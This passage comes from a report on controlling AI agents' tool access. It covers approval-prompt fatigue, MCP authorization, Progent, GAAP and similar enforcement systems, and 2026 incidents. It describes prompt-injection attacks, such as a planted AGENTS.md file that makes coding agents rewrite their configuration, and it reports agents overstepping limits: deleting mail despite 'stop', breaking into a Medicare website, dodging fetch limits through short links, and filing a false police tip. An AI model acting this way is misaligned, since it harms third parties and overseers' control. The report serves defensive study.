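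A workplace survey by researchers at the business software company SAP found an even stronger desire for control. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports that 95% of respondents wanted a human to confirm every critical business decision before an agent acted on it. In addition, 86% wanted a human to keep ultimate authority, including the ability to override or switch off the agent, and 85% wanted the agent to enforce access limits based on each user's role.

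The survey in *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) had only 22 respondents, so a single answer changes a percentage by about five points. They were developers, software architects, product owners and data scientists at a workshop about AI agents, and may not resemble other office workers. The survey recorded what they wanted but didn't test whether they would check an agent's requests properly.

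The accompanying interviews show more clearly which decisions people want to be asked about. Interviewees considered a decision critical if, for example, it involved spending above a set limit, determined the choice of supplier or affected employees. They did not want to manage every step. This suggests that an agent could satisfy many of these wishes with a few well-chosen prompts, rather than by asking about every tool call.

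### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts may stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. The best data are Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, which produces many prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The steps users take to avoid prompts are more revealing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

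Anthropic also tested people's attention directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

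The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing prompts with automatic review as the default. Both are reasons to be wary of the exact figures. But the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, although testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot be the main explanation, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Most of them seem not to have been examining prompts to begin with. Yan's experiment does not contradict this, because its participants saw at most 18 prompts and answering them was the whole task.

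Automatic review makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that automatic review was arguably worse for someone who already checked every action carefully, though judging by its own figures, few people seem to be this careful.

### Whether better prompts would help

People may decide badly because the permission prompts are bad. A user who sees only a line of code has little information to base a decision on, so their mistakes are not good evidence that showing people tool calls is pointless.

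*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Of those, 80 involved users who had let actions run without a prompt, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts also give people little reason to keep prompts switched on. Because the analysis covers only failures, it can't show how often prompts prevent harm.

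Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out what Claude intends to do, so it is easier to judge than a single command. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different solution, so the difference doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that varied the prompt. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent had copied raw invoice rows into a file several steps earlier, and now asked to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient were both permitted, so volunteers could detect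 the problem only from the agent's earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Improper requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
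| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen summarized the relevant history in one statement, for instance that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Participants had to judge for themselves whether this was allowed.

Better information clearly reduced improper approvals, mostly because of the added facts. Organising those facts may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points fewer improper approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Participants did equally badly with both screens on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, approving seven of 30 with each.

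The detailed screens brought this improvement, but decisions took at least twice as long as with the short description, and participants found the work considerably more demanding. They also refused slightly more of the requests they should have approved. Detailed screens are therefore more practical for a small number of important tool calls.

Clear wording alone does not seem to be enough to stop people from approving overreach. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and included the relevant data, recipient or amount, yet participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions. The two better screens in the study by Hossain and colleagues also repeated the user's original instructions, which gave people something to compare the request with. The instructions may explain why those screens did better, but the experiment added them and the log together, so it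 can't separate their effects.

Showing people more information can backfire. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed that anything was wrong. Security warnings often increased participants' trust in the agent, apparently because they took a warning as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and made it easy to check the facts.

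The contrast between these experiments suggests that a person's role matters as much as the prompt. With only a short description, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of improper requests. Anthropic's testers, who were busy writing code, refused 13.6%. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, but the volunteers had only to review requests, and half of those they saw were improper. An office worker whose assistant is nearly always right would be closer to the testers. Better prompts are worth having, but companies shouldn't count on them to stop a rare and serious mistake when the person answering is trying to get something else done.

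## Mechanisms that limit tool calls, and tests of them

Software can refuse a tool call without a person watching. In deterministic enforcement, ordinary code rather than a model checks each call, and it gives the same answer every time for the same call. The code applies bad rules as reliably as good ones, so much depends on who or what writes the rules.

The office assistant looks up Dana Ortiz in the customer database, then emails her about the new meeting time. Software could check these two tool calls at four points.

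| Check | Lookup | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The assistant has a lookup tool but no tool for exporting the database | The assistant has an email tool |
| Access token | The call carries the user's authority, or the assistant's own | The call carries the user's authority |
| Rule on inputs | The assistant may look up only Dana | The assistant may write only to Dana |
| Data tracking | The software labels the record as private | The software checks whether labelled data may go to Dana |

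Leaving a tool off the list is the simplest limit, provided that software also rejects calls to unlisted tools. But a list can only permit or exclude a whole tool. In an early test of their system Progent, Shi and colleagues compared it with a defence in which a model chose the tools a task needed and removed the rest. The model sometimes removed a tool the task needed. It also sometimes left one the attacker could use, because the harm often depended on the tool's inputs. The office assistant has the same problem because it needs the email tool, which an attacker would also need.

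### Access tokens in MCP

*Authorization*, the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 28 July 2026 that covers access tokens, makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with MCP and still run its tools for anyone who can reach it. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission to make it. MCP's token rules follow OAuth, a standard that lets people allow one service to use their account on another. If a server supports authorization and clients reach it over HTTP, the web's usual protocol, it should follow these rules. A server that runs as a program on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from the settings there.

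If the customer database's server does support authorization, the first lookup works roughly like this:

1. The client sends its request without a token. The server rejects it and tells the client where to find the authorization server, which issues tokens. It should also list the permissions the request needs, which OAuth calls scopes.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in a browser and the user approves the access. The client has to name the MCP server on which it intends to use the token.
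3. The authorization server sends back a code, which the client exchanges for a token.
4. The client repeats its request with the token, and includes the token in every later request.
5. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server.

Each token works with one server. The database server must reject a token meant for the email server, and it must not pass tokens on to other services. A dishonest calendar server could misuse the calendar token, but the database server would refuse it if the database server's developers had followed the rules.

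Scopes apply least privilege rather coarsely. When a token lacks a required scope, the server should name it, and the client can then request a new token. The client should ask for the missing scope along with all those it requested before, so that it keeps access it still needs, but the token's permissions therefore tend to grow over a long task. If the server's first rejection names no scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol maintainers intend that list to cover only basic functions, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

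*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the changes since the protocol launched in November 2024 without an authorization framework. The maintainers added one based on OAuth in March 2025 and tied tokens to particular servers that June. In November 2025 they added a new way for clients to identify themselves to authorization servers, and in July 2026 they deprecated the older way. Servers from the protocol's first year may still rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

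The July revision also requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, whenever the response includes that information. Otherwise, a client that deals with many servers could accept a response from the wrong one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists this check as one of six refinements. Others cover how a client keeps its earlier scopes when it asks for more, and how it can request refresh tokens, which let it renew its access without another approval. Tabata stresses that none of the refinements introduces a fundamentally new idea about authorization. They make it clearer which server a client should trust, but they do not determine whether the assistant should open Dana's record.

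A client can act for a user or on its own behalf. In the office example, the company gave a database login only to the assistant, so the token would identify the assistant, not the employee. The database would then answer a question regardless of which employee had asked the assistant, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem again.

### A decision for each call

If the assistant's token has a scope for reading customer records, the token is valid for Dana's record and the other ten thousand. Somebody approved that scope before the assistant knew which customer the request concerned. A server may ask for different scopes depending on a call's inputs, but a separate scope for every customer would be unwieldy.

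Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose deciding separately whether to allow each tool call. AuthZEN is a standard interface through which one program requests such a decision from another. Their draft, dated February 2026, lists what the decision needs beyond OAuth: the identities of both the agent and its user, the particular resource, and context such as the tool's inputs. In its main example, the software converts an agent's call to a tool named "get_customer" into a request with four parts.

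| Part of the question | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alice, a user | The access token |
| Action | get_customer | The tool's name |
| Resource | Customer 12345 | An input to the call |
| Context | The agent's identity, and case 67890 | The token, and an input to the call |

A decision service compares this with the company's policy and permits or refuses the call. Either the MCP server or a gateway in front of it queries the service and enforces the decision before the tool runs. For the office assistant, the policy might permit a lookup only if the customer has a meeting with that employee. It could also require that the employee have permission to open the record without the assistant, which would enforce the ban on AI-only tools for this database. As its designers describe it, CrabOS's single entry makes no such comparison.

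The draft standardises the request to the decision service and leaves the policy to the company. The model writes two of the values in the example, the customer and the case number. If a prompt injection led it to name the wrong customer and a plausible case number, the request would look proper unless the decision service checked that the case belonged to that customer. The user's and agent's identities are harder to fake because they come from the token.

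The tool provider must mark each tool as compatible and describe in its definition how the inputs fit the four parts. An unmarked tool gets no such decision. One call can require several permissions. Copying a file, for example, requires read access in one place and write access in another. The software builds each question only from the token and the current call, so when the assistant emails Dana, the decision service can check her address but not which earlier results went into the message.

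### Progent: rules on tools and inputs

Progent also checks each call's inputs, but it can tailor its rules to the task. A rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions. With Dana's address filled in, a rule for the assistant's email would look like this:

`allow send_email when { to == "<Dana's address>" }`

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and "forbid" rules override "allow" rules. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an error message explaining why, so the agent can try another way. It can also stop the agent or ask the user.

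A company can set some rules for all tasks, such as a ban on bulk exports, and no rule for a single task can override them. A language model writes the rules for each task, at first using only the tool definitions and the user's request. The office user didn't name the client, so the first rules might allow the assistant to search the calendar and little else. After a tool call, the model may propose new rules.

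Progent adopts proposed rules automatically if they allow no calls that the current rules forbid. Any other change needs approval. For example, if the current rules let the assistant email anybody, Progent would automatically accept a rule limiting it to Dana's address. If they didn't allow email, even a rule allowing only that address would need approval. Progent compares the rules using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold. A prompt injection in Dana's record might cause the model to propose a wider rule, but it can't change the result of the solver's comparison, so the wider rule would still need approval.

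Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in what the agent reads. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was in use. On another test set, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

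The experiment automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a user who agrees to everything. Approval therefore stopped no attacks, and the low attack success rates depended on GPT-4o, which wrote the rules. Its first set of rules alone reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This is encouraging for careless users, but the main results don't show how much protection the solver adds when a user reviews each expansion. Users would have few to review, since only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

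In tests of an earlier version, attack success depended heavily on the model that wrote the rules, because ordinary code enforced even bad ones. With four weaker models, such as GPT-4o mini, allowing updates to the rules substantially raised attack success compared with keeping the first rules. Even with GPT-4o, an injected request to permit the attacker's tools raised the attack success rate on banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%.

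That version also took about three times as long per task. Of the 13.25 seconds, the agent itself used 4.5, the model spent 8.75 writing and updating rules, and checking the calls took 0.002. A company that can write its rules in advance would avoid nearly all of this delay.

These were older models, and Progent probably helps less when an agent already resists attacks well. When the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time without Progent and 0.9% with it. The rules may be more useful against a new kind of attack, because Progent would block an email to a stranger however the attacker phrased the instruction.

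Progent doesn't address attacks that need no extra access. Shi and colleagues give the example of text that tricks an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options, and they removed two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo. The sample rule likewise lets the assistant tell Dana about the hospital, because it restricts only who receives the email. Progent can check an input against a pattern, but a pattern that catches every mention of a hospital would be hard to write and would block some harmless messages.

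### GAAP: following private data

The hospital appointment came from the calendar search and reached Dana through the email tool. Each call was acceptable by itself. GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system by Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, tracks private data from one call to the next and checks who would receive it. One of its permissions for the office user might be:

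| Private data | External party | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Results of this week's calendar search | Dana's email address | Deny |

If the user has already decided, GAAP applies that decision. Otherwise it pauses the agent and asks, then saves the answer unless the user permits the disclosure just once. It handles a task in four steps:

1. The model writes a plan consisting of tool calls and "if" conditions. A later call can use an earlier result by its number, so the model need not see the result.
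2. GAAP's own software runs the plan and labels each piece of private data with its source.
3. The labels spread to anything that depends on the data. If the plan sends an email only when the calendar shows a certain event, the email gets the calendar's label even if its text doesn't mention the event.
4. Before each call, GAAP compares the labels on the inputs with the user's permissions for whoever would receive them.

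GAAP uses short annotations for each tool to identify who receives what data, for instance that the recipient of an email is an external party. Without them, GAAP might have to ask the user for permission to share all their files with everyone the email server can reach. Stanley and colleagues expect volunteers to write and check a public library of annotations.

The company that runs the model counts as an external party too. If the assistant's model needs to read the calendar before it can write to Dana, GAAP first checks whether the user has agreed to show the model the calendar. GAAP also logs disclosures. If the agent gave an airline the user's passport number last week, GAAP treats a confirmation from the airline as possibly containing the number, unless an annotation rules this out.

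GAAP could catch the hospital leak because the model wrote the email after reading the calendar results, so the text would carry their label. But the label doesn't identify which event the email mentions. Refusing permission would block the whole email, and granting it would disclose the hospital detail along with the new meeting time. A tool that returned each event separately, with its own label, would allow a more selective choice.

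The team tested privacy on 20 tasks with 48 tools, adding each of seven prompt injections to every task. All the systems used GPT-5.6 Sol. In one alternative, a second model read the agent's full context and then judged each call. In another, Conseca, an isolated model wrote rules from trusted information.

| System | Injections that succeeded on at least one task, out of 7 | Ordinary tasks lost compared with the unprotected agent, out of 20 |
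|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 7 | – |
| Model as judge | 5 | 1 |
| Conseca | 5 | 0 |
| GAAP | 0 | 2 |

The judge and Conseca did worst when an attack hid the private data among calls that looked intended. GAAP only had to detect that a Social Security number was about to go to somebody the user had not approved, so it didn't have to recognise the attack. Stanley and colleagues designed this test for the threats that GAAP addresses, and they answered GAAP's questions with permissions defined in advance wherever they could. The result shows that GAAP enforces a user's decisions, but not that those decisions are good. Participants in the permission experiments often approved things they had not asked for.

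In larger tests, GAAP completed tasks about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks, and did 10% worse on AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks that call for more unexpected steps. Both tests assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Some failures occurred because the model had written instructions before seeing the results they applied to. In one shopping task, the plan ruled out a second checkout attempt under any circumstances, but the shop only required a one-time code before the agent tried again.

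Running both sets of tasks with GAAP cost about $81, compared with $28 for the unprotected agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Over a series of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, while Conseca asked 0.2. Without saved answers, GAAP would have asked 3.8. Eighty of those tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers would probably prevent fewer questions for someone with more varied work.

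GAAP protects only confidentiality. A prompt injection could still make the assistant cancel every meeting in the calendar, as long as no private data went to an unapproved party. It also doesn't protect data that users type into their requests. If the office user had mentioned the hospital in the request instead of writing only "tell them why", GAAP would have treated that information as public.

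### An agent with its own permissions

Companies can also divide a task among several agents, so that no agent has all the tools and data. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) tested this in an application that writes medical reports about synthetic patients. In the original design, one agent had every tool. The application built prompts from copies of records held on the user's side, where the database's access controls no longer applied. All requests also shared one conversation, so an attack in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

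Kearns argues that an application should treat an agent as a new kind of user, with its own permissions and logs. The redesigned application splits the work among four agents. The agent that compares X-rays, for example, has no access to patients' demographic data. Each agent has a list of allowed tools, and ordinary code rejects and logs any other call. The application's server now builds the prompts, and each agent starts without the history of earlier conversations.

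Kearns ran 500 attacks using five small models. One type of attack altered requests on their way to the server and succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. This type doesn't apply to the new design, because users can no longer edit the prompts in transit. The other attacks placed instructions in clinical notes or in the records the agents search, and their results depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

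| Attacker's goal | Success, original design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make the agent misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 40.0% | 0% |
| Change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis | 58.8% | 40.0% |

No attack on the new design obtained a patient's record. In six trials, the model attempted the call the attacker wanted, and the tool list blocked it. This is direct evidence that such a list can stop an attack that has already fooled the model.

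Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the diagnosis. An agent that writes reports must be able to state a diagnosis, so the attacker needed no additional tool or data. Attacks of this kind placed in clinical notes succeeded about as often as before (73.3% compared with 76.7%). Two of them, written as a physician's instructions, worked on every model in both designs. A doctor reading the altered report would see nothing unusual.

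The new design also improved accuracy on ordinary work, from 72.5% to 86.5% across 800 reports. The median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and the type of report. Costs rose by at most 20%, except for one model that cost 51% more on Covid-19 reports.

The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded before, but it changed many things at once, so least privilege can't be credited with the whole improvement. The tool list stopped six of these attacks and a filter for suspicious text stopped at most six more. The cause of the other 31 is unknown. Kearns also wrote and scored the attacks alone, and sorted them by goal only after seeing the results. The difference between attacks meant to misuse a tool and those meant to change a diagnosis is probably too large to come from the sorting, but the exact percentages are less certain.

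Kearns suggests having ordinary code copy the diagnosis from the diagnostic program into the report after the model has finished writing. Nobody has tested this in the application yet. The office assistant could use the same method, with code filling in the meeting time from the calendar so that no text in Dana's record could alter it.

### When the agent has a shell

An agent with shell access can bypass many of these limits. If the office assistant is allowed to email only Dana but can also run any command, it may be able to email someone else with a command-line program. Progent could check the command's text against a pattern, but that check would not cover the contents of a script that the command runs.

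Some mechanisms don't check shell commands. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no changes to the agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy can't check tools built into the agent, and in many coding agents these include a shell. Developers can cover the built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's code. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for assistants whose tools have well-defined inputs, partly because the scripts that coding agents write during a task are harder to analyse.

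*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program for running agents that sends local tools, plugins and MCP tools through one permission system. The model only proposes a call, and the surrounding application authorises it. Using one system makes developers less likely to protect one route and forget another. However, Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety. Once the application has allowed a script to run, the script can do several things that the model never proposed as separate calls.

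A company that gives its assistant a shell therefore has to limit the files, credentials and network connections that the shell can use. Alier Forment and colleagues found that instructions alone may not be enough. The limits should also cover the credentials of MCP servers on the user's own computer, because a shell running under the same account may be able to read them.

### A review of 21 proposals

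Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026, including Progent and GAAP, and also tested commercial agents. All 21 systems let permissions differ between users. Michael and Roesner classified each system by how users specify what they want, how the system derives its internal rules from this, and how it enforces those rules. Some systems use several approaches.

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
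|---|---|
| Specifying | Nothing for the user to specify (5); ordinary language (6); labels such as "public" and "private" (3); a choice of fixed options (5); structured rules (2); any program the user writes (1) |
| Deriving | No translation into rules (1); a model predicts the rules from the request or context (7); a model translates the user's instructions (4); ordinary code translates them (2); the system uses the user's choices exactly (9) |
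| Enforcing | The agent's own cooperation (1); checks by the tool provider (1); review by a model (3); checking code that a model writes for each request (3) or once for each policy (1); ordinary code (12); the user's decision at the time (3) |

The designers mostly pursued three aims. Twelve systems require little effort from users, 11 state their rules formally and unambiguously, and 12 enforce them deterministically. Five of the low-effort systems also enforce their rules deterministically and two state them formally, but according to Michael and Roesner, no system fully achieves all three.

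Two systems come close. AC4A accepts instructions in ordinary language but doesn't specify the formal basis of its rules. It also relies on checks by tool providers, who could use a model to perform them. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and deterministic enforcement but repeatedly asks the user to decide on exceptions.

A model writes most of Progent's rules, the rules are formal, and ordinary code enforces them, so Progent arguably meets all three aims. The review appears to classify it instead by the rules that users write themselves, which take some skill to write. But Progent's model-written rules depend on a model to determine what the user wants, which is risky, as the results with weaker models show. The gap that Michael and Roesner identify is therefore perhaps better described as a lack of systems that determine a person's wishes correctly and with little effort from that person.

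The review also found that none of the designers has formally proved that their enforcement code works as intended, although this code is a practical place to start formal proofs because it is a small part of an agent. It found that only six of the systems, including Progent and GAAP, clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Commercial agents have other faults but do better on this point.

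### Fixed rules compared with review by a model

Users can't easily inspect the automatic reviewers in commercial products. A prompt injection that works on an agent can also work on a reviewer that reads the same emails and web pages. In Stanley and colleagues' test, most of the injections got past the judge at least once.

Deterministic enforcement can fail for a similar reason. Michael and Roesner classify Conseca as deterministic because ordinary code checks its calls, yet just as many injections got past it. A model had written Conseca's rules, and some permitted calls an attacker could use. "Deterministic" describes how a system applies its rules, so buyers should also ask where the rules came from.

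Model reviewers have one advantage over the fixed rules described here: they can interpret text. A model could detect that an email about a meeting mentions a hospital, or that a diagnosis contradicts the test result beside it. The rules would miss the mention of a hospital unless somebody had written a pattern for it. A model may also be a better reviewer than a busy person, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

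Companies can use both. Ordinary code should enforce the rules they can state exactly, such as which records the assistant may open and whom it may write to. A model can then review the content of the calls the code allows. If the model misses the mention of the hospital in the office assistant's email, Dana will still learn about the appointment, but a rule on recipients will keep the email from going to anyone else.

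## Incidents involving agents' access to tools

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents used ordinary access to email, files or the web in ways that nobody had approved. Some of these incidents were failures of access control, in which software allowed a tool call that it should have refused. Others were failures of visibility, in which nobody who could have responded learned of the call until weeks or months later, and some involved both kinds of failure.

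### An inbox and an instruction to ask first

Yan opens the paper on standing rules with an incident in which a safety researcher gave an open-source agent access to a real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages without confirmation and continued after the researcher told it to stop. Yan, whose account is second-hand and one sentence long, does not say how many messages the agent deleted or whether the researcher recovered them.

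The main problem was that the agent had permission to delete and only a sentence in its instructions told it to ask first. Visibility mattered less, since the researcher noticed the deletions while they were happening. As Yan points out, such an instruction is not necessarily an enforced limit. A model may follow it nearly every time, but when it doesn't, no software blocks the call. The application could instead have held every deletion until the researcher clicked a button.

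Typing "stop" has the same weakness because it gives the model more text to read, and an application may not pass that text on until the current step has finished. A stop button that makes the application refuse all further tool calls works whatever the model writes next. A login with permission to move messages but not delete them would also have limited the damage, even if the researcher had been away from the screen.

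### Instructions in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an attack that the company's monitoring software interrupted on a customer's computer. A coding agent was about to install a software package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it had come from a file named AGENTS.md in the user's Downloads folder. Developers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how to work on a project, and an agent that starts in a folder containing one treats its contents as instructions. The customer did not know how the file had got there.

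The company's explanation is that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose its name and contents. The company's software stopped the customer's agent before any of the attacker's code ran, so the complete attack has happened only in its tests. In those tests, a web page planted the file, and the attack worked on both Codex and Claude Code. The file made the agent rewrite its own configuration, which could lead it to install malware or hand over its login token. A coding agent's configuration usually also lists its MCP servers, so the same method could register an attacker's server. The model would then read that server's tool definitions in every later session, as in the laboratory experiments on tool poisoning.

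This was mainly a failure of access control, because the agent could change the settings that determined its own access. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the file is working as designed. But the design itself seems to need changing. An application could ask the user before it follows an instruction file in a folder it has not used before, and ordinary code could block any configuration change that the user did not make directly.

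The alert came during the session only because the package was already recorded as malicious. The campaign behind it had gone largely unnoticed for about two years, during which the same command would probably have looked routine. A log of the agent's commands would also have been of limited use without a record of what the agent had read, because the command alone does not show that a file in Downloads prompted it.

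The number of people exposed is uncertain. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside a Downloads folder, and that roughly a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Each customer is a whole company, so a single employee running an agent this way may be enough for the company to count. Elsewhere, however, the same report gives "half" as the share of companies whose employees run these assistants at all. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

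### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the June 2026 breach of an Australian government website from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

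In its email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. The model needed no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* listing adds that the agent reportedly got around repeated access blocks.

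Both the website and OpenAI failed to control access. The website ran commands that anyone could send it, and OpenAI let an agent with a research task send such commands to a real website. A list of the agent's tools would have given little warning, because research agents are expected to have web access. A ban on AI-only tools would not have helped much either, because the agent exceeded its user's permissions without a tool built for that purpose. A company that wants to keep an agent within its user's permissions therefore has to check what each tool call does, as well as which tools the agent has.

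The breach then went unreported for almost three months.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
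| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other government bodies have heard | 92 |

OpenAI had kept the necessary records, but nobody recognised the breach in them for up to 54 days. It found the incident by reviewing what it described as billions of evaluation and training runs. Services Australia's server had also received the agent's requests, but the agency apparently noticed nothing wrong until it read the email.

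The records were also detailed enough for OpenAI to tell the agency what the agent had read and written, and to offer supporting evidence. A log containing only the names and times of tool calls would have shown little more than a series of web requests.

OpenAI then knew about the incident for 29 days without telling the agency, a delay that better logs would not have shortened. When it did write, it used an address meant for security tips from the public, where the email sat unread for about a day and a half. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the situation "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and concedes that it should have handled its response better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four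 agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI had by then named four Australian agencies whose websites its models had accessed in June.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A short link redirects to another address, so a check on the address the model writes may not cover the page the tool opens.

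Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) identified one of them as the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably didn't mislead any investigators. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

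The agent had no special access, since any member of the public could have filled in the same form, but its access was not limited to suit its task. If the task only required reading web pages, a tool that could not submit forms would have been enough. A permission prompt would have helped only if somebody had been there to answer it, and often nobody is when a company runs large numbers of tests.

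Anthropic could see the call in its records, but the police could see only the tip, and an ordinary web form doesn't reliably show whether a person or an agent filled it in. With the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed, the website could have rejected the submission, or the police could at least have known whom to contact. Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. This is a blunt form of access control, and it rules out evaluations that need the real web.

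### Delay as a measure of audit quality

A company can learn a lot about its audit logs from how long an improper call goes undiscovered. If nobody reads the logs for two months, the company can still use them to explain an incident, but not to contain it.

| Incident | When it happened | When somebody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted inbox | Not stated | During the session |
| Planted instruction file | Not stated | During the session, before the installation |
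| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August |
| False police tip | July | Within about two months, including the time taken to report it |
| Intrusion during a Claude security test | January | August |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have been online. The search missed some tests that had also been online. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and found among them the fourth incident, which happened in January.

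The transcript went unnoticed for about seven months because Anthropic didn't know which tests had internet access. With a reliable record of each agent's tools and connections, Anthropic would have known where to look. Users likewise need to know what an assistant can access.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four known cases is limited evidence that a search this large would catch others, and a search for break-ins may be poor at finding a false statement on a form.

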